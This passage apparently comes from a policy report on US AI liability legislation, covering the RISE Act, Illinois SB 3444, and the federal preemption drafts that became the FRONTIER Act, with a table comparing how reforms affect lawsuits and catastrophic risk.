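The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from suits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their AI for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model and keep it up to date, and it would lose protection if it acted recklessly. The bill would make more information public but prevent many of the lawsuits in which it could be used. Lummis argues that professionals can judge an AI's advice if they understand its limits. That is reasonable for a lawyer checking a citation, but less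 so for a doctor who can't see why a model missed a tumour. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill has not passed and will lapse in January.

SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage, if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published the reports but was careless would have owed nothing for the harms that worry safety researchers most. Illinois instead adopted SB 315, a law on frontier AI safety.

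Supporters of safe harbours argue that a company will invest in safety if it knows what the law requires. But a company that meets those requirements has no financial reason to do more, and legislators don't yet know which precautions are enough for frontier AI.

Preemption threatens claimants in a less obvious way, by blocking state disclosure laws that could give them evidence. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One target was a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office. Copyright owners could use those summaries as evidence. The Institute for Law & AI called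 the draft the best federal framework so far but said it shouldn't pass without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

In July Obernolte introduced a revised version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, including SB 53, but leave general law in place, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The hospital could still sue for negligence, but it could no longer argue that the developer had broken SB 53 and would have to find a substitute in the federal rules. According to the same post, if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban on state rules would remain.

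The bill would impose stronger penalties than SB 53, up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks, which no damages suit can do. The June draft protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The revised July bill does less for them, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that it gives them no way to report violations.

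*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that negotiators were discussing a duty to design AI products safely in September. The bill would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators hadn't published a text, so it was unclear whether injured people could sue for breaches of the duty. A discussion draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would also impose a duty of care and override some state rules. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) notes that the draft's exceptions may leave states considerable room to apply their general laws.

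### Comparing the reforms

In the table below, E marks an entry based on evidence and J marks a judgment. Almost all are judgments, because few of these reforms have been in place long enough for anyone to measure their effects.

| Reform | Barrier removed | Likely effect on the enforcement rate | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing for testers | Detection | Moderate rise in hiring cases (J) | None (J) |
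| Public reports of outcomes by group | Detection | Large rise in hiring cases, if they cover age (J) | None (J) |
| Incident reports that claimants can obtain | Detection, evidence | Small rise for injuries from frontier models (J) | Small reduction, mainly because officials learn of near misses (J) |
| Whistleblower protection | Detection, evidence | Small rise (J) | Possibly a larger reduction, because staff can warn officials before a release (J) |
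| Three-part access test | Evidence | Small rise, since federal judges already granted about two-thirds of the civil requests that Mahon Scoles counted (E for the count, J for the effect) | Very small reduction (J) |
| Right to query a system | Detection, evidence | Large rise in hiring cases (J) | None (J) |
| Duty to keep logs and old models | Evidence | Moderate rise in all kinds of cases (J) | Small reduction (J) |
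| Higher fee awards | Money | Moderate rise for small claims (J) | Very small reduction (J) |
| Fixed damages with a private right of action | Money | Large rise for breaches that are easy to prove, as Illinois's biometric law suggests (E) | Very small reduction (J) |
| Limits on arbitration | Money | Moderate rise for group claims (J) | Very small reduction (J) |
| Liability shield for frontier disasters | None; it adds one | Falls to zero for ordinary carelessness (E, from the terms of SB 3444) | Small increase, since developers could never have paid for the largest losses (J) |
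| Preemption of state disclosure rules | None; it may add one | Falls unless federal rules produce equally useful records (J) | Depends on whether federal powers are stronger than the state rules they replace (J) |
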